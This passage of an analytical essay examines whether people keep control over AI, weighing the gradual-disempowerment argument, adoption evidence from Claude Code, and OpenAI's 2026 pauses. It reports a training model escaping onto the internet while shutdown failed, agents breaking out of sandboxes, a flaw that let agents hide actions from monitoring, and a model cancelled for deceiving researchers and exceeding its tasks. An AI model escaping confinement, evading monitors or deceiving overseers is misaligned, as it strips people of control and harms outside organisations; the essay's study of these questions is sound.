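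Machines can also act faster than people can stop them. In September 2026 a model that OpenAI was training got onto the internet. OpenAI had full authority to stop it throughout. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

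Doctors who rely on software may lose some of their skill, but a profession can also run short of trained people before software takes over the work. Once people expect AI to do a job, firms have less reason to train anyone for it and students have less reason to choose it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this anticipatory disinvestment in *Gradual Disempowerment*. If few students become radiologists because they expect software to read the scans, hospitals may have to use the software ten years later even if it turns out worse than hoped.

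People can also lose the choice through a series of small decisions. A manager at a bank that makes 200 kinds of decision might hand one of them to a program every month, always choosing the one where the program has the best record. Each step would be easy to defend and to undo. After ten years the program would make 120 of the 200, and the bank would no longer employ enough people to take them back, even though nobody had ever asked whether it should be able to run without the program.

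### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues combine these pressures into an argument that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system tries to seize it. They call a social system, such as an economy or a state, aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
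2. They do so for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking instead, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. A company can use its wealth to influence policy, and then use the policy to become wealthier.
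6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case they could not even keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues point out that workers have received about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. Shops provide what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. States also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that wants to fire on a crowd currently needs soldiers willing to do it, but automated forces might not refuse.

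Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a partial precedent. These states live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can give less weight to what citizens want. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing those companies to pay everyone an income would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living when the government had little need of them. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but have a shrinking share of influence. Rising incomes therefore wouldn't show that people were still in charge.

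The second premise is open to challenge, though. Children and pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on both, because pensioners vote and other people care about children. Norway is still a democracy despite its large oil income, though it was one long before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whose cooperation the state still needs. They say the importance of this dependence is hard to see because nobody has seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody knows whether votes and affection would be enough on their own.

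Another objection is that the argument assumes continued technological progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds that they share the assumption that technology will advance without interruption while people gradually lose power. A disaster or a change of government could interrupt that progress. But the conclusion can still hold if the interruptions are too short for people to rebuild the skills and institutions they have lost.

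Competition can also favour firms that delegate less. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports that fear of rogue agents is leading firms to limit how much the agents may do alone. A company whose agent deletes its customers' records will lose business to a more careful rival. The incentive to be careful is much weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, because they have no business to take elsewhere.

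### Institutions and slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is more optimistic. They see AI as an important but normal technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than something like a separate species with a will of its own. In their view, people can keep control through the institutions that adopt AI, and slow adoption gives those institutions time to adjust.

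In the imaginary market, the unchecked firms took 25 years to pass half of all sales, and courts, insurers, unions and voters can do a lot in that time. If those firms had grown by 50% a year, they would have passed half within seven years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed, which people can measure, although nobody can be sure the past rate will continue.

Kulveit and colleagues would object that time helps only if the institutions stay independent of the AI systems they are meant to control. They describe politicians who formally make the laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them. A committee set up to review those systems might need more AI to understand them.

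*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is. For example, a developer could build a very capable agent that still stops for approval. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that more capable systems must have more freedom, but it leaves the decision with developers, and competition may push them to grant more autonomy.

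Narayanan and Kapoor's account relied on organisations to act sensibly, and the security failures of 2026 challenged that assumption. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) respond with what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. According to The Indian Express, they now argue that companies should be liable for harm their agents do, even if it is unintended or happens during internal testing. Liability for ignoring basic safety rules would give firms a reason to invest in control.

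That proposal fits the problem because it makes a firm pay for harm to outsiders. But it changes the original reassurance to say that institutions will keep people in control if somebody strengthens them first. The firms that would have to pay may lobby against the proposal, as the fifth premise of gradual disempowerment would suggest.

### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives unusually detailed evidence on how much people delegate. The company studied Claude Code, its own programming agent, and nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers built on its models.

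Claude Code users can turn off its requests for permission by switching on full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 did it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

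Anthropic thinks people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve every step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more sceptical and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Four extra interruptions in 100 turns does look small compared with a doubling of sessions without approval. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases), and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption therefore doesn't always mean that somebody caught a dangerous mistake.

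The comparison may also exaggerate how much people change. Users who dislike delegating may stop using the product before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting ones in the experienced group.

Even so, these users kept the allocation decision. Much like the neighbour with the manual dial, a programmer can switch auto-approve off whenever she likes, though her approval means something only if she can still read the code well enough to judge it.

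People were less involved in the work of customers' agents when the tasks were harder. They had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, and in 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore supervise least closely where mistakes are hardest to spot.

Some of the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that adoption lags behind ability. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was steady and didn't jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic infers that the models could already have worked more independently than people let them. But this also means delegation could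 increase a good deal without any new model.

Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on its users' hardest tasks doubled. Better results are a sensible reason to intervene less, but the manager of the imaginary bank also used them to justify each step.

Anthropic reports that 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules kept staff from checking the data by hand. The figure also covers single actions, such as sending an email, and doesn't measure how much a company depends on its agents. A company might be unable to manage without them even if every action they took was reversible.

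Delegation has since extended to AI development. According to Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now*, Amodei admitted in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to build the next generation of AI and that this had started inside Anthropic. An AI developer that delegates too much affects which models everyone else can choose from, whereas a programmer who does so mostly affects her own project.

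### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI interrupted its own plans several times in 2026, which is some evidence of whether people can still reverse a decision to press ahead. Immediately after the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research systems and had testers attack them. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety.

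OpenAI's pause in AI training was partial. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing in mid-August, while the largest planned runs remained on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The September escape led to a second pause, which lasted 11 days. OpenAI attributed the escape to a configuration error and used the pause to have teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October.

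OpenAI deserves credit for looking for these holes, but it had already tested its defences during the August pause, and a model still got out within weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but in late October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood said they had not verified this.

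OpenAI also cancelled a model before release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company had planned to release the model in October, but that in internal tests it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

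OpenAI mostly responded to its models' hacking ability by limiting their use instead of withholding them. In August it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", a danger level the company defines itself. OpenAI announced controls that included isolated test environments and monitoring of the model whenever it acted as an agent, according to the office of US Representative Lieu. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

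GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September. According to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking by November and was OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. Ordinary subscribers could use it, with more monitoring and stricter filters. Releasing it may be reasonable if the filters work, but OpenAI sets the level, rates the model and chooses the safeguards.

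| Decision | Who made it | On what information | Known cost | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training, summer | OpenAI | The July break-in | Delays to research | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs |
| Pause in training, September | OpenAI | A model's escape during training | Lost training time | 11 days |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Its own tests | A missed October launch | About seven weeks until a successor came out |
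| Limits on Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI | Its own tests | Extra monitoring, and a less useful product for some customers | Still in place in November, in a revised form |
| Refusal to slow AI development | President Trump | He dismissed the companies' warnings | Unknown | Since September, in softer language |

### The calls to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down because AI was improving faster than anyone could understand or control. Altman and Musk agreed. According to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI laboratories signed a letter asking for some mechanism to slow the laboratories down. The people building AI may be asking somebody else to slow it because each believes that stopping alone would only help a rival.

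To address that belief, Amodei wants outside evaluators to work in every laboratory with the same access as staff, and companies then to agree limits on speed. Hindustan Times reports that Trump called the industry's warnings a "hoax" and said new rules would ruin American firms while China raced ahead. He has since softened his language.

Trump's refusal was also an allocation decision by an elected official, and it left the pace of development to the companies. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI had said in September that work could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer". Two months later OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, and Bloomberg described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing intensely for business customers.

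### Who was deciding?

On one reading, these events show that people still decide. No machine prevented OpenAI from pausing its training. The company accepted delays and abandoned a launch in the middle of a race, which would have been impossible if a crude version of the competition argument were true. The pauses didn't ruin the company either. By November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it said its new model had beaten Anthropic's best on a test of professional work.

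Some changes are lasting. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which the models have tools. It also says that it requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and that this slows its releases.

But a two-week halt is an easy test of whether a company can stop, and gives little evidence that it could stop for two years. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also didn't require a clear choice between safety and profit, because customers don't want a model that ignores their instructions. It would be harder to withhold a model that obeyed its customers and sold well but endangered other people.

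The other reading is that a few firms decide, and only after something has gone wrong. The New Indian Express notes that OpenAI paused "on its own judgement" and then moved on. Hugging Face had no say in the tests that led to the attack, but had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations had no say in how OpenAI confined the agents, and some may not have known there was anything to decide until OpenAI told them.

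Outsiders also depend on the companies for information. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, argues in The Indian Express that if only the firms that build a technology can understand it, only they can credibly define its risks. The UK's AI Security Institute reportedly now gets five days to test models before release, down from five weeks. That is enough time to check for known dangers, but it leaves little chance of finding new ones.

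People, not machines, made these decisions, as the first reading says, but the second reading is right about which people made them, and that matters more to anyone outside the companies. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review its judgements and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but both belong to OpenAI. None of its pauses in 2026 tested what would happen if outsiders thought a model too dangerous to train and the company disagreed.
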